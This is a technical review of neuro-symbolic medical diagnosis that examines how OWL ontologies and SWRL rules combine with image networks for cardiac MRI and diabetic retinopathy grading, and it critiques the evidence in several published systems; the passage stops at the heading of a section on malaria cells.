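# Medical ontologies and rules in deep-learning diagnosis: how they constrain image networks, and whether they make them more interpretable and reliable

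## Ontologies, rules and image networks: the background

A neuro-symbolic diagnostic system combines a neural network trained on medical images with medical knowledge written in a form a computer can process. The network turns pixels into predictions or measurements. The written knowledge supplies definitions (a retinal haemorrhage is a kind of retinal lesion) and rules (a patient with these findings has this grade of disease). Researchers have built such systems for retinal photographs, blood smears, chest X-rays, heart scans and skin lesions, mostly hoping the written knowledge will make the network easier to understand and less prone to error. Leiser, Rank and colleagues reviewed 177 papers that combine domain knowledge with machine learning in medicine. They name limited explainability, lack of data and insufficient robustness as the problems that motivate this research. They also found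 that most of the methods fit only one specific problem, so a good result in one system is weak evidence that another will work.

Whether ontologies and rules make image networks more interpretable and reliable depends a lot on what the networks output, how people write down the medical knowledge, and where the two connect.

### What an image network outputs

A classification network takes a whole image and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. A segmentation network assigns each pixel, or each voxel in a three-dimensional scan, to a structure. For a heart scan, the labels might be the cavity of the left ventricle, the cavity of the right ventricle, the heart muscle (myocardium) and background. The network gives every voxel four probabilities that add up to one, and the program keeps the label with the highest. This last step, the argmax, discards the probabilities themselves,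 so a voxel with a 0.51 probability of being muscle looks the same in the finished mask as one with a probability of 0.99.

The usual measure of a mask's quality is the Dice score, which compares the predicted region $X$ with a reference region $Y$ that an expert has drawn:

$$\text{Dice}(X,Y) = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

An image network computes its output using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A clinician cannot read a diagnosis from them because no single weight stands for "enlarged ventricle" or any other clinical idea. *Fully Convolutional Multi-scale Residual DenseNets for Cardiac Segmentation and Automated Cardiac Diagnosis* (2018) describes a heart-segmentation network that is small by the field's standards but still has about 371,000 parameters. Its developers displayed the filters that the first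 layer had learned and found them "not intuitively interpretable". Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image where a network's internal units respond most, offer limited help. *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments on chest X-ray networks in which the heat maps did not reliably pick out medically relevant regions unless human experts had defined those regions.

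### Ontologies and medical vocabularies

An ontology is a formal, machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Most medical ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), an open standard of the World Wide Web Consortium. OWL has classes (kinds of thing), properties (relations between things, or between a thing and a value) and individuals (particular things). A toy fragment about the heart, in simplified notation, could look like this:

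```
LeftVentricle            is a kind of   HeartChamber
HeartChamber             is a kind of   AnatomicalStructure
hasChamber               links a Patient to a HeartChamber
hasDiastolicVolume       links a HeartChamber to a number

patient_17               is a           Patient
lv_17                    is a           LeftVentricle
patient_17               hasChamber     lv_17
dilated_cardiomyopathy   is a           HeartMuscleDisease
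```

The first four lines hold for every patient. The rest describe particular individuals, and a hospital system would add similar lines for each new scan.

Real ontologies are much larger. In *DMTO*, El-Sappagh, Kwak and colleagues (2018) present an ontology for type 2 diabetes treatment that has more than 10,700 classes and 277 properties. They wrote about 9% of these themselves and imported the rest from ten existing ontologies. Such reuse works because medicine already has large shared vocabularies. The best known is SNOMED CT, which gives each clinical concept a numeric code, so that two hospitals using different words for the same disease can record the same code. The US National Library of Medicine distributes it, and the library's *SNOMED CT International Edition* page describes it as a common language for indexing, storing, retrieving and aggregating clinical data. New editions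 appear monthly, most recently in November 2026. RadLex, from the Radiological Society of North America, is a similar vocabulary for the terms radiologists use in their reports.

Vocabularies like these mainly define terms and classify them under broader ones. They do not contain the thresholds at which a measurement becomes a diagnosis, so somebody has to get those from clinical guidelines and specialists and write them as rules.

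### The form of a SWRL rule

The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) adds if-then rules to an OWL ontology. A rule has the form

$$A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_n \rightarrow B$$

where the commas mean "and". Each $A_i$, and $B$, is an atom: a class with a variable, such as `Patient(?p)`, a property with two arguments, such as `hasChamber(?p, ?c)`, or a built-in operation such as a numerical comparison. A question mark indicates a variable. If some choice of individuals and values makes every atom on the left true, the atom on the right must be true as well.

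Heart disease offers a convenient example, because CREATIS, a medical imaging laboratory in Lyon, hosts a public set of heart scans with numerical diagnostic criteria. The set belongs to the Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge (ACDC) and covers 150 patients of the University Hospital of Dijon, 30 in each of five groups. In CREATIS's *Databases* pages, dilated cardiomyopathy means a left ventricle that holds more than 100 mL per square metre of body surface when full, together with an ejection fraction (the share of that blood that leaves the ventricle with each beat) below 40%. As a SWRL rule:

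```
Patient(?p) ^ hasChamber(?p, ?c) ^ LeftVentricle(?c)
  ^ hasDiastolicVolume(?c, ?v)  ^ swrlb:greaterThan(?v, 100)
  ^ hasEjectionFraction(?c, ?e) ^ swrlb:lessThan(?e, 40)
  -> hasSuspectedDiagnosis(?p, dilated_cardiomyopathy)
```

A program called a reasoner applies such rules. Pellet, which El-Sappagh and colleagues use, is a common choice because it handles both OWL and SWRL. It searches the recorded facts for individuals that fit the left side of a rule, adds the right side as a new fact, and then checks whether that fact triggers further rules, a procedure called forward chaining. The reasoner also uses the ontology's hierarchy. In the diabetes system, one rule mentions cerebrovascular disease in general. The rule applied to a test patient whose record contained a particular kind of stroke, which had no rule of its own, because the ontology lists that stroke under cerebrovascular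 disease.

Reasoners also detect contradictions. *On the Potential of Logic and Reasoning in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Herron, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2024) illustrates this with everyday photographs. Its ontology restricts the property "wear" to wearable things and puts surfboards in a class that cannot overlap with wearable things. If a network predicts that a dog is wearing a surfboard, and a program enters this as a fact, the reasoner finds an inconsistency. The system can then discard the prediction or penalise the network for it during training.

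SWRL is limited when a guideline requires counting findings or establishing that one is absent. A more basic limit, which applies to any logical language, is that sound reasoning guarantees that the conclusion follows from the facts and rules, but not that the facts are right.

### From a segmented region to a recorded fact

With a segmentation network the facts come from counting voxels. Suppose the network labels 14,000 voxels as left ventricular cavity when the heart is full, and 9,100 at the end of the beat. In a scan where each voxel stands for 0.015 mL (1.5 square millimetres of image, one image every 10 mm, which is within the range of the ACDC scans), the volumes are 210 mL and 136.5 mL. For a patient with a body surface of 2 square metres the first figure becomes 105 mL per square metre, and the ejection fraction is (210 − 136.5) / 210, or 35%. An ordinary script does this arithmetic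 and writes two lines into the ontology:

```
lv_17   hasDiastolicVolume     105
lv_17   hasEjectionFraction    35
```

Every atom of the rule now holds, so the reasoner records a suspected dilated cardiomyopathy for patient 17. It can also list the atoms that led to that conclusion. A cardiologist who disagrees can check the volume against the image or dispute the threshold, which is an advantage over a probability alone.

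The network's mistakes carry over to the rule, though. If the true cavity has 14,000 voxels when full and the network misses 6% of them along the edge, the measured volume drops to 98.7 mL per square metre and the rule no longer fires. The reasoner then derives nothing, which is different from deriving that the patient is healthy. The faulty mask still has a Dice score of 0.97, which most people in the field would call excellent. An error that barely lowers the Dice score can therefore change the result of a rule with a sharp threshold, and the logic cannot detect the error.

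The rule is also too simple, since CREATIS lists exceptions to its criteria. A patient with an enlarged left ventricle and a low ejection fraction, but abnormal contraction in only some segments of the muscle, belongs in the group with a previous heart attack, because the ventricle can enlarge as an adaptation to the attack. The rule would misdiagnose this patient. Adding an atom about the pattern of contraction would require the network to measure contraction segment by segment, which is harder than measuring a volume. CREATIS also advises against forcing patients with borderline values into any one class, as a plain if-then rule does.

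Few systems run an OWL reasoner on a network's output. Herron and colleagues examined the results of an earlier survey of 476 papers combining machine learning with Semantic Web technologies (the family of standards to which OWL belongs). About 20 of the papers mentioned using reasoning to infer new knowledge. Herron and colleagues located 17 of those and found OWL reasoning in five. They also describe a surgical system that applies OWL reasoning to the output of two networks. One network recognises the current step of an operation and the other predicts the next step. The reasoner, Pellet, uses both steps to infer the phase of the surgery and the instruments in use.

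### KI-GCN: a graph of the heart without rules

Most systems that segment an image and then diagnose from the result use no logic. These include several from the 2017 ACDC competition, in which medical knowledge guided the choice of what to measure. *Automatic Segmentation and Disease Classification Using Cardiac Cine MR Images* (2017) reduces each patient to 14 numbers, including ventricular volumes, ejection fractions, height and weight, and passes them to a random forest, in which 1,000 decision trees vote on the diagnosis. *Automatic Cardiac Disease Assessment on cine-MRI via Time-Series Segmentation* (Isensee and Jaeger, 2017) uses measurements designed to reflect what clinicians look at, and reached 92% accuracy on the test set.

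KI-GCN, short for Knowledge Integration Graph Convolutional Network, puts a little more knowledge into the machinery. Chaban, Manziuk and colleagues, in *Intelligent information system for knowledge integration into artificial intelligence models*, first segment the heart and then build a graph whose nodes are the segmented structures, such as the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the myocardium. Each node carries measurements from the mask: volume, surface area, sphericity and the displacement of its centre. Edges join structures that touch or work together. The graph then passes through layers of the form

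$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the features of all nodes at layer $l$, $\tilde{A}$ records which nodes share an edge and joins each node to itself, $\tilde{D}$ rescales by the number of edges, $W^{(l)}$ contains learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each layer uses the learned weights to combine a structure's features with those of its neighbours. A final step pools the nodes and predicts one of the five ACDC groups.

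The segmentation part scored a mean Dice of 0.939 on ACDC, roughly matching the 0.941 of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation method that configures itself for each dataset. The graph did not affect this score, since it operates on finished masks. Diagnostic accuracy was 94.0%, against 89.1% for an ordinary small neural network on hand-made features. Chaban and colleagues attribute the 4.9-point gain to modelling the heart as a graph of connected structures. In their own comparison, a graph network without the knowledge edges already reached 92.7%, which leaves 1.3 points for the anatomical knowledge, or about two patients in a dataset of 150. They give no error bars for these accuracies. The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well the classifier ranks patients) inconsistently, as 0.964 in the text and 0.935 in the plot.

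The "knowledge" in KI-GCN is a fixed list of which heart structures connect to which. The system has no thresholds, if-then rules or reasoner, so it has no constraints that an output could violate. Its weights $W^{(l)}$ are as unreadable as those of any other network.

### Where knowledge can enter

KI-GCN builds knowledge into the network's structure. Knowledge can also be added elsewhere, and where it is added determines what it can change.

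- In the structure, knowledge makes some patterns easier to learn. It guarantees nothing about any particular output.
- In the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, designers can add a penalty for outputs that break a rule (a logic loss). This pushes the weights towards compliance. After training the rule is gone, and the network may still break it on a new image.
- An intermediate layer of concepts makes the network predict named findings, such as haemorrhages, before the diagnosis. The step from findings to diagnosis may be a second trained layer or hand-written rules like the one for the dilated ventricle. Doctors can inspect the findings and correct them, provided that the output labelled "haemorrhage" really responds to haemorrhages.
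- A check on outputs leaves the network alone and rejects predictions that contradict the ontology. It can stop every violation of a stated rule, and it lets through every error that happens to be consistent with the rules.
- An explanation afterwards uses the ontology to describe a prediction already made. The prediction stays the same, right or wrong.

Some systems combine several of these, but the variety of designs seems to be smaller than the literature suggests. The keynote *Design patterns for neuro-symbolic medical decision support systems* (van Harmelen, May 2026) analysed some 40 medical systems and found that all of them are refinements of five basic architectures, each made of a handful of components. The five go back to an earlier classification in words and informal diagrams. *A Boxology-Based Analysis of Design Patterns for Neuro-Symbolic Medical Decision Making Systems* (Ng,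 ten Teije and van Harmelen, 2025) made them precise and checked them against 68 systems, using the box-and-arrow notation from *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021). The five architectures classify whole systems by how data and knowledge flow through them, so they do not correspond one-to-one with the entry points above. They make systems easier to compare but don't indicate performance, since two systems with the same diagram can differ greatly in accuracy.

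### Interpretability, faithfulness, rule satisfaction, reliability and trust

Papers on these systems tend to claim several benefits at once and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another, even though a system can easily have one benefit without the others.

Interpretability means that a person can follow how a system gets from its input to its output. The diabetes ontology is highly interpretable in this sense because all 214 of its SWRL rules are open to inspection. But El-Sappagh and colleagues demonstrated the chain of inference on only one patient, whose data they entered by hand, and left evaluation by users to future work. Readers can therefore see what the system would recommend and why, but not how often its recommendations would be good.

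The heart-segmentation network with the unreadable filters is the reverse case. Combined with hand-made measurements and an ensemble of classifiers, it diagnosed 100% of the ACDC test patients correctly on the competition's leaderboard. This still falls short of reliability, which means staying accurate and well calibrated on new patients, scanners, hospitals and rare conditions. According to CREATIS, the test set has 50 patients, ten per group, from the same hospital as the training data. Chaban and colleagues also tested their segmentation on scans from other vendors' machines, where mean Dice fell only from 0.939 to 0.927, but they report diagnostic accuracy only on ACDC.

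An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the network's prediction, and a readable explanation can still be unfaithful. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, a method that explains a network's predictions from health records by fitting a small decision tree to the network's behaviour around one patient, using a disease classification to guide the fitting. The tree's fidelity to the network, which measures how well their outputs agree, reached 0.89. However, a tree can agree with a network while relying on different features. Showing that both rely on the same features requires a different test, usually one that alters the input and measures how the prediction changes.

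From here on, "consistency" means rule satisfaction, the degree to which outputs comply with the stated rules. A classifier can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that calls every patient healthy never breaks the rule that a diagnosis of dilated cardiomyopathy requires a diastolic volume above 100 mL per square metre, but it would miss the disease of four in five patients in the ACDC dataset.

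The trust that matters clinically is appropriate trust, meaning that users rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Users may tell a researcher that they trust a system without doing this. Chaban and colleagues call their design, KI-GCN, "clinically trustworthy", and their evidence is its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Its average calibration error was 0.04, and 0.03 after a standard correction. These are good results for reliability. But no clinician took part in the evaluation, so we don't know whether doctors would follow KI-GCN on the cases it gets right and overrule it on the 6% it gets wrong.

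## Grading diabetic retinopathy with SWRL rules

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness, but timely treatment greatly reduces the risk, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and grade the images. Rules suit this task unusually well because ophthalmologists already grade by named findings, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls), haemorrhages (leaked blood) and hard exudates (yellowish deposits of fat and protein). If a network can find these lesions, a few SWRL rules should be able to assign the grade.

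### From photograph to grade

Alkwzahy (2025), in *DR-MobiCB-Onto*, proposes a system that works this way. A photograph goes through five steps:

1. Filters reduce noise and raise contrast. A program also masks the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, because a detector can mistake it for an exudate.
2. A clustering method outlines the thick blood vessels. It splits the image into blocks, groups similar pixels within each block, and merges the groups across blocks.
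3. A lesion detector looks for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. It is MobileNetV3, a small network suited to phones, with two additions. An attention module gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter for lesions, and dilated convolutions (filters with gaps between their sampling points) take in a wider area without extra parameters.
4. A program records each detected lesion under an ontology class. Haemorrhages get the code CDMO_0000123 from a Chinese diabetes ontology, and hard exudates get DMTO_0000914 from the diabetes treatment ontology of El-Sappagh and colleagues.
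5. The reasoner Pellet applies SWRL rules to these records and derives a severity grade.

The network's work ends at step 3, so the rules cannot recover a lesion it has missed.

The source of the rules is also unclear. El-Sappagh and colleagues did not design their treatment ontology for grading retinas, so someone had to write the grading rules separately. Alkwzahy prints one but does not say how many others there are or who checked them. By contrast, a Chinese diabetes-care project published all 192 of its SWRL rules, and *Telehealth System Based on the Ontology Design of a Diabetes Management Pathway* traces 83 of them to medical guidelines, 44 to clinical experience and 65 to both.

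### The published rule against the international scale

In simplified notation, the printed rule is:

```
hasLesion(?x, Hemorrhage) ^ nearMacula(?x)
  -> suggestsGrade(?x, ModerateNPDR)
```

A haemorrhage near the macula, the central area of the retina that provides sharp vision, suggests moderate non-proliferative diabetic retinopathy (NPDR). NPDR covers the stages before fragile new vessels start to grow.

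The standard to compare this with is the international severity scale. According to the AAO, the American Academy of Ophthalmology, specialists developed it because the grading system of clinical trials had too many levels and complicated rules for everyday practice. They agreed on the new scale through a workshop in 2002 and published it the following year. The criteria, as listed in *Diabetic Retinopathy Disease Severity Scale*, are:

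| Grade | Findings |
|---|---|
| No retinopathy | The retina looks normal |
| Mild NPDR | Only microaneurysms |
| Moderate NPDR | Anything beyond microaneurysms that does not meet the criteria for the severe grade |
| Severe NPDR | No signs of proliferative disease, and any of: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of 4 quadrants; definite venous beading (veins shaped like a string of beads) in 2 quadrants; prominent intraretinal microvascular abnormalities in 1 quadrant |
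| Proliferative retinopathy | New vessels, or bleeding into or just in front of the vitreous gel |

These criteria do not include distance from the macula. *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003) uses it in a separate scale for macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, so the printed rule seems to mix the two scales. It will often give the right answer anyway, since any haemorrhage means the eye has more than microaneurysms. But it would give the same answer if the haemorrhage were one of a hundred, and no answer if the haemorrhage were at the edge of the retina.

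The rule also has a formal problem. It uses a single variable, `?x`, for the thing that has the haemorrhage, the thing that lies near the macula and the thing that receives the grade. If `?x` is an eye, the rule requires the eye to lie near its own macula. If `?x` is a lesion, the rule grades the lesion instead of the patient's eye. A correct version needs separate variables for the eye and the lesion.

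### Three eyes worked by hand

This example uses three invented eyes and assumes for now that the network detects everything correctly. Eye A has ten microaneurysms and nothing else. Eye B has one large haemorrhage far from the macula. Eye C has 25 haemorrhages in each quadrant, some of them near the macula.

| Eye | International scale | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mild | No grade |
| B | Moderate | No grade |
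| C | Severe | Moderate |

The printed rule grades none of the three correctly. Alkwzahy presumably has other rules, so the fairer question is whether any set of SWRL rules could grade all three correctly.

**Eye A** looks the easiest and turns out to be the hardest. A first attempt might be:

```
hasLesion(?e, ?m) ^ Microaneurysm(?m) -> hasGrade(?e, Mild)
```

This rule fires for eye A, but also for any severely diseased eye that has a microaneurysm. The scale requires microaneurysms *only*, so the rule needs another atom meaning "and no other lesion", which SWRL does not have. O'Connor's Stanford lecture slides, *The Semantic Web Rule Language*, illustrate the problem with a rule that would class a person with no car as carless. Such a rule is impossible in SWRL because the person may turn out to have a car.

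This is because OWL and SWRL make the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the records is unknown, not false. Many databases and programming languages instead treat whatever they cannot prove as false, which is called negation as failure. Under that rule, ten microaneurysms and no recorded haemorrhage would be enough for "mild", whereas Pellet draws no conclusion from the missing record.

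**Eye B** only needs a rule without the location:

```
hasLesion(?e, ?h) ^ Haemorrhage(?h) -> hasGrade(?e, Moderate)
```

In the Oslo screening study *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, graders counted an eye with only microaneurysms or dot haemorrhages as mild. Under that convention, the rule would overgrade every eye with a single dot haemorrhage. To avoid this, the ontology would need separate classes for dots and larger bleeds, and the network would have to distinguish them. The boundary between mild and moderate disease affects follow-up. Under the guidelines that *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* summarises, patients with mild disease return for screening after a year and those with moderate disease after six months. Moderate disease is also the level at which a non-specialist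 grader must refer the patient to an ophthalmologist.

**Eye C** requires counting, which an ordinary SWRL rule cannot do because, as O'Connor explains, adding another fact could make the count wrong. OWL can express "at least 21 haemorrhages in this quadrant", because further haemorrhages can't make that false. But OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. Given 25 recorded haemorrhages, `h_1` to `h_25`, the reasoner cannot rule out that they are all the same haemorrhage, so somebody must also state that they are all different.

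A simpler solution is to count the haemorrhages in each quadrant outside the ontology, as a script did with the heart's voxels in the earlier example, and record the numbers. A SWRL rule can then compare each number with 20. Romero-Aroca, Garcia-Curto and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution of Microaneurysms and Hemorrhages*, used an automatic image-reading system to count microaneurysms and haemorrhages in four quadrants of the retina, partly on Messidor photographs.

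Even so, eye C ends up with two grades. The rule for eye B grades it moderate because it has a haemorrhage, and the counting rule grades it severe. SWRL is monotonic, meaning new facts can add conclusions but never withdraw any, so the reasoner keeps "moderate" after deriving "severe". If the ontology also states that an eye has only one grade and that the grades are distinct, the reasoner reports a contradiction. Some systems use such contradictions to reject a network's output. A program can delete the facts and start again, but it then chooses between the two grades outside the logic.

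Rules can avoid part of this problem by concluding "at least mild", "at least moderate" or "at least severe". These conclusions can all hold together, and no later finding makes them false. But positive findings can only establish a lower limit on severity. Telling a patient that the disease is no worse than mild also requires establishing that no findings were missed.

### When the detections are uncertain

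Real detectors do overlook things, and, as with the heart volumes, a sharp threshold can magnify small errors. Suppose a detector finds 90% of haemorrhages, misses them independently of one another and raises no false alarms. In a quadrant with 25 haemorrhages, it has a 90% chance of finding at least 21. The rule for severe disease needs that in all four quadrants, and the chance of this is

$$0.902^4 \approx 0.66$$

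So a third of eyes like C would no longer be graded severe. The rule would fire for only about 1% of eyes with 22 haemorrhages per quadrant, which are still severe on the international scale.

Rules that need only one lesion are vulnerable to the opposite error. If each of eye A's ten microaneurysms has a 5% chance of being mislabelled as a haemorrhage, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A single mistake would give the patient a moderate grade and an unnecessary referral. The 5% rate is illustrative, not measured from Alkwzahy's detector, but the example shows that accurate labelling of single lesions does not guarantee accurate grades.

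The threshold of 20 also depends on the source. Guideline Central's *AAO Digital GUIDELINES Apps (free trial)* reproduces a US definition that requires "severe" haemorrhages and microaneurysms in each quadrant, with no number. The German-language guideline *Diagnostics, treatment and monitoring of diabetic eye disease (Update 2026)* (2026) appears to apply the limit of 20 to microaneurysms and haemorrhages together. An eye with 15 microaneurysms and ten haemorrhages in every quadrant would be severe on that reading and moderate under the criteria in the table above. Whoever writes the rule has to choose one definition, but the written rule at least shows which one they chose.

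### Ways around the limits

The most direct remedy is to close the world explicitly, by adding a statement that the recorded lesions are the only ones:

```
eye_A   hasLesion only   {ma_1, ma_2, ..., ma_10}
```

Since all ten lesions are microaneurysms, the reasoner can now derive that eye A has only microaneurysms, and a rule or class definition can grade it as mild. The definition must also require at least one microaneurysm, because an eye with no lesions also logically has "only microaneurysms". A program has to rewrite the statement whenever somebody adds a lesion, because a newly recorded haemorrhage would otherwise contradict it.

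Researchers have also proposed adding negation to the language. In 2003 the developers of SWRL left negation for a later version, but DAML (2003), the programme that hosted their proposal, noted that suitably restricted rules could be extended with negation as failure and priorities between conflicting rules. Priorities would resolve the grade of eye C by letting "severe" override "moderate". Alcaraz Calero, Muñoz Ortega and colleagues (2012) later worked out such an extension in *A Non-Monotonic Expressiveness Extension on the Semantic Web Rule Language*. Another option is to leave the ontology unchanged and apply the closed-world assumption in a query. Lecture notes from the University of Göttingen show how a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for this kind of data, can test that something is *not* provable.

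All of these make it possible to grade eye A, but they treat a haemorrhage the network did not report as absent, which is only as safe as the network is sensitive. The risk is greater for findings that no detector looks for. The lesions Alkwzahy lists are microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, but not venous beading, microvascular abnormalities or new vessels. A rule that checks for "no signs of proliferative retinopathy" by negation as failure would therefore succeed for every patient, including those with proliferative retinopathy. According to the AAO, beading and microvascular abnormalities are also the findings that best predict progression to proliferative disease. The open-world assumption fairly reflects what one photograph establishes about a patient. It makes sense to treat an unreported finding as absent only where somebody has measured how often the detector misses that finding.

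Probabilistic and fuzzy ontologies deal with the hard thresholds instead. A probabilistic ontology attaches probabilities to facts and calculates the probability of a conclusion. For example, an eye might have microaneurysms and three doubtful spots, each with a 30% probability of being a haemorrhage. A 50% cut-off discards all three spots, so the disease is graded as mild. A probabilistic system would calculate a $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%, chance of at least one haemorrhage and so of at least moderate disease. That is more useful to a screening service, provided that the probabilities are well calibrated and the three errors are independent, which they would not be if dust on the lens caused all three spots.

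A fuzzy ontology attaches degrees of truth to vague terms, such as "near the macula" or "prominent". It suits the vague parts of the grading scale, but it should not replace probability. In the usual fuzzy logic, an "or" takes the highest degree among its parts, so the three doubtful spots would give a degree of 0.3, and more spots like them would not raise it.

### SRL, a newer rule language

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is now developing a rule language with negation and counting built in. Its first public draft was W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Rules* (2025), from December 2025, which introduced the Shape Rules Language, or SRL. The latest draft, W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 RL* (2026), dates from 26 November 2026 and changes the name to SPARQL-RL, while keeping SRL as the short form. The language is still a working draft. A rule for eye A could look like this:

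```
RULE  { ?eye :hasGrade :mild }
WHERE { ?eye :hasLesion ?m .  ?m :type :microaneurysm .
        NOT { ?eye :hasLesion ?x .  ?x :type ?t .
              FILTER(?t != :microaneurysm) } }
```

The `NOT` condition holds if the engine finds no lesion of another type. The engine sorts the rules into layers (stratification) and runs every rule that could add a lesion before it evaluates the `NOT`, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which the rules were written. If a second photograph adds a haemorrhage, a new run produces a new set of conclusions without "mild".

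SRL can also count the haemorrhages in each quadrant, which covers eye C. In W3C's own example, which counts security flaws in software, a component without flaws gets no count rather than a count of zero. A quadrant without haemorrhages would likewise get no count, so a rule that tests for zero would never fire.

SRL does not guarantee that a rule engine can explain its conclusions. For *Does SRL Pave the Road to Explainable Reasoning?*, Maes, Tam and colleagues (2026) built two SRL engines, one from scratch and one on top of an existing SPARQL engine. The engine built from scratch passed all 166 official conformance tests and can show which rules led to a conclusion. The SPARQL-based engine passed 154, failing only tests in which it should have rejected invalid input, but it lists derived facts without recording how it reached them. The July draft of SRL, which the study used, permits this.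 The November draft specifies that a query returns values for its variables, but those values don't show the derivation either. An ophthalmologist could therefore receive a grade from a fully conformant engine with no more explanation than a neural network would provide. SRL also treats detections as plain facts, so lesions that the network is uncertain about or has learned wrongly remain a problem.

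### The reported accuracy

Alkwzahy tested DR-MobiCB-Onto on two public sets of retinal photographs, Messidor-2 and the Indian set IDRiD. The main evidence for the ontology is an ablation study, which compares versions of a system with and without particular parts. Alkwzahy reports these accuracies:

| Version | Messidor-2 | IDRiD |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion detector alone | 84.92% | 86.14% |
| Detector + vessel segmentation | 88.74% | 89.63% |
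| Detector + dilated convolutions | 90.56% | 91.47% |
| Detector + "ontology interpretation" | 92.83% | 93.92% |
| Full system | 97.40% | 96.80% |

On both sets, the ontology adds almost eight percentage points, the largest gain from any single part. There are strong reasons to doubt this result, though it would be impressive if it held up, because the rules don't change the network.

The clearest is arithmetic. Precision is the share of a system's positive calls that are correct, recall is the share of true cases it finds, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. For the full system on Messidor-2, Alkwzahy gives a precision of 95.98, a recall of 94.43 and an F1 of 96.85. The first two imply

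$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 95.98 \times 94.43}{95.98 + 94.43} = 95.20$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must lie between them, and 96.85 is impossible. Averaging over several grades could not produce it either. In each grade, F1 is at most the ordinary mean of precision and recall, so the average F1 is at most the mean of average precision and average recall, here 95.21. The reported F1 for IDRiD is also too high, at 95.88 where precision and recall give 94.71. The F1 scores of the competing segmentation networks in the same table are correct, so a mistake in the formula is unlikely.

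All ten of the full system's scores are also identical in two tables, one comparing it with networks that segment images and the other with networks that classify them. Segmentation scores are normally based on pixels and classification scores on images, so even one exact match would be surprising.

The results section opens by describing SPOT-Route, a system from a different project that detects passengers in public transport video and schedules vehicles. The software and hardware details that follow, including "simulated transit data and onboard video streams", belong to that system. Readers who want to reproduce the retinal experiments don't know what they ran on.

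Other details are puzzling too:

- Alkwzahy describes IDRiD as having about 103 test images. An accuracy of 96.80% would mean 99.7 correct images, unless the figure counts lesions or averages several runs, and the paper mentions no repeated runs.
- The printed rule produces a grade from the international scale, but Alkwzahy describes the Messidor labels as classes 0 to 3 and the labels of Messidor-2 and IDRiD as grades of macular oedema. The paper does not explain how a rule's output becomes a right or wrong answer on these labels.
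- With the ontology, the area under the ROC curve rises from 0.903 to 0.968 on Messidor-2. This measure needs a score that ranks patients, whereas a SWRL rule yields a grade or nothing. Alkwzahy does not describe how the two combine.

Any one of these problems could be a slip in preparing a short conference paper, and none proves that the system doesn't work. But together they make the accuracy figures unusable as evidence for or against the ontology. The claim of interpretability has even less support. Alkwzahy calls the system "explainable and usable in real-world medical settings", but shows no explanation for an actual eye, and no clinician judged one.

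### What a sound ablation would need

Even if its numbers were correct, the study would still lack the most informative comparison, the full system without the ontology. The ontology adds 7.9 points to a weak detector, but it might add much less, or nothing, to one that already uses vessel segmentation and dilated convolutions.

A better experiment would train the lesion detector once, freeze it, and grade the same eyes in three ways: with the network's own grade, with the rules, and with a small decision tree that receives the same lesion counts but has no medical knowledge. If the tree did as well as the rules, the benefit would come from counting lesions and not from the ontology. Chaban and colleagues ran a control of this type for their heart graph, and most of the gain disappeared. The experiment could also run the rules on lesions that experts had marked by hand. Any remaining errors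 would come from the rules, and the difference from the automatic version would come from the detector.

The experimenter would have to report how often the rules give no grade or two grades, since a system can look more accurate if those eyes are left out. The 7.8-point gain on IDRiD amounts to eight of 103 images, and with that sample size the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 93.9% is about 4.6 points either way. Repeated training runs and tests on a second hospital's photographs would show whether the gain is reliable. Testing the explanations would require a separate study in which ophthalmologists see them while deciding cases, including some that the system gets wrong.

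### A bone-disease ontology without results

Dao and Ly (2025), in *Ontology-Based Knowledge Representation for Bone Disease Diagnosis*, are more open about missing evidence. They worked with a trauma and orthopaedic hospital in Ho Chi Minh City on an ontology of bone diseases with SWRL rules, meant to guide networks that read X-rays and answer questions about them. They state in the abstract that "experimental validation remains pending" because they lack data and computing resources, and they report no accuracy for any network. In the results section, however, they refer to "validation using 1,247 cases" from the hospital. They break these cases down by disease and body part (876 injuries, 241 tumours and 130 inflammations) but do not compare the system's diagnoses with the correct ones.

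They do publish several rules, and a reader can check those without any data. One of them diagnoses a broken hip:

```
BoneDisease(?d) ^ hasSymptom(?d, Pain) ^ hasLocation(?d, FemoralNeck)
  ^ hasAgeGroup(Patient, Elderly)
  -> suspectDiagnosis(?d, FemoralNeckFracture)
```

This rule does not require a fracture on the X-ray, so a painful tumour in the same place would also count as a suspected fracture. `Patient` lacks the question mark that denotes a variable, so the rule does not connect the age group to the person with the disease. Another rule states that osteomyelitis, a bone infection, requires antibiotics. As written, it prescribes every antibiotic in the ontology to every case, and since SWRL conclusions are permanent, a recorded allergy could not cancel any of them. These faults are easy to find and fix because the rules are in print, whereas in DR-MobiCB-Onto a reader can do this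 for only one rule.

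## Using an ontology to check outputs: malaria cells and clinical guardrails

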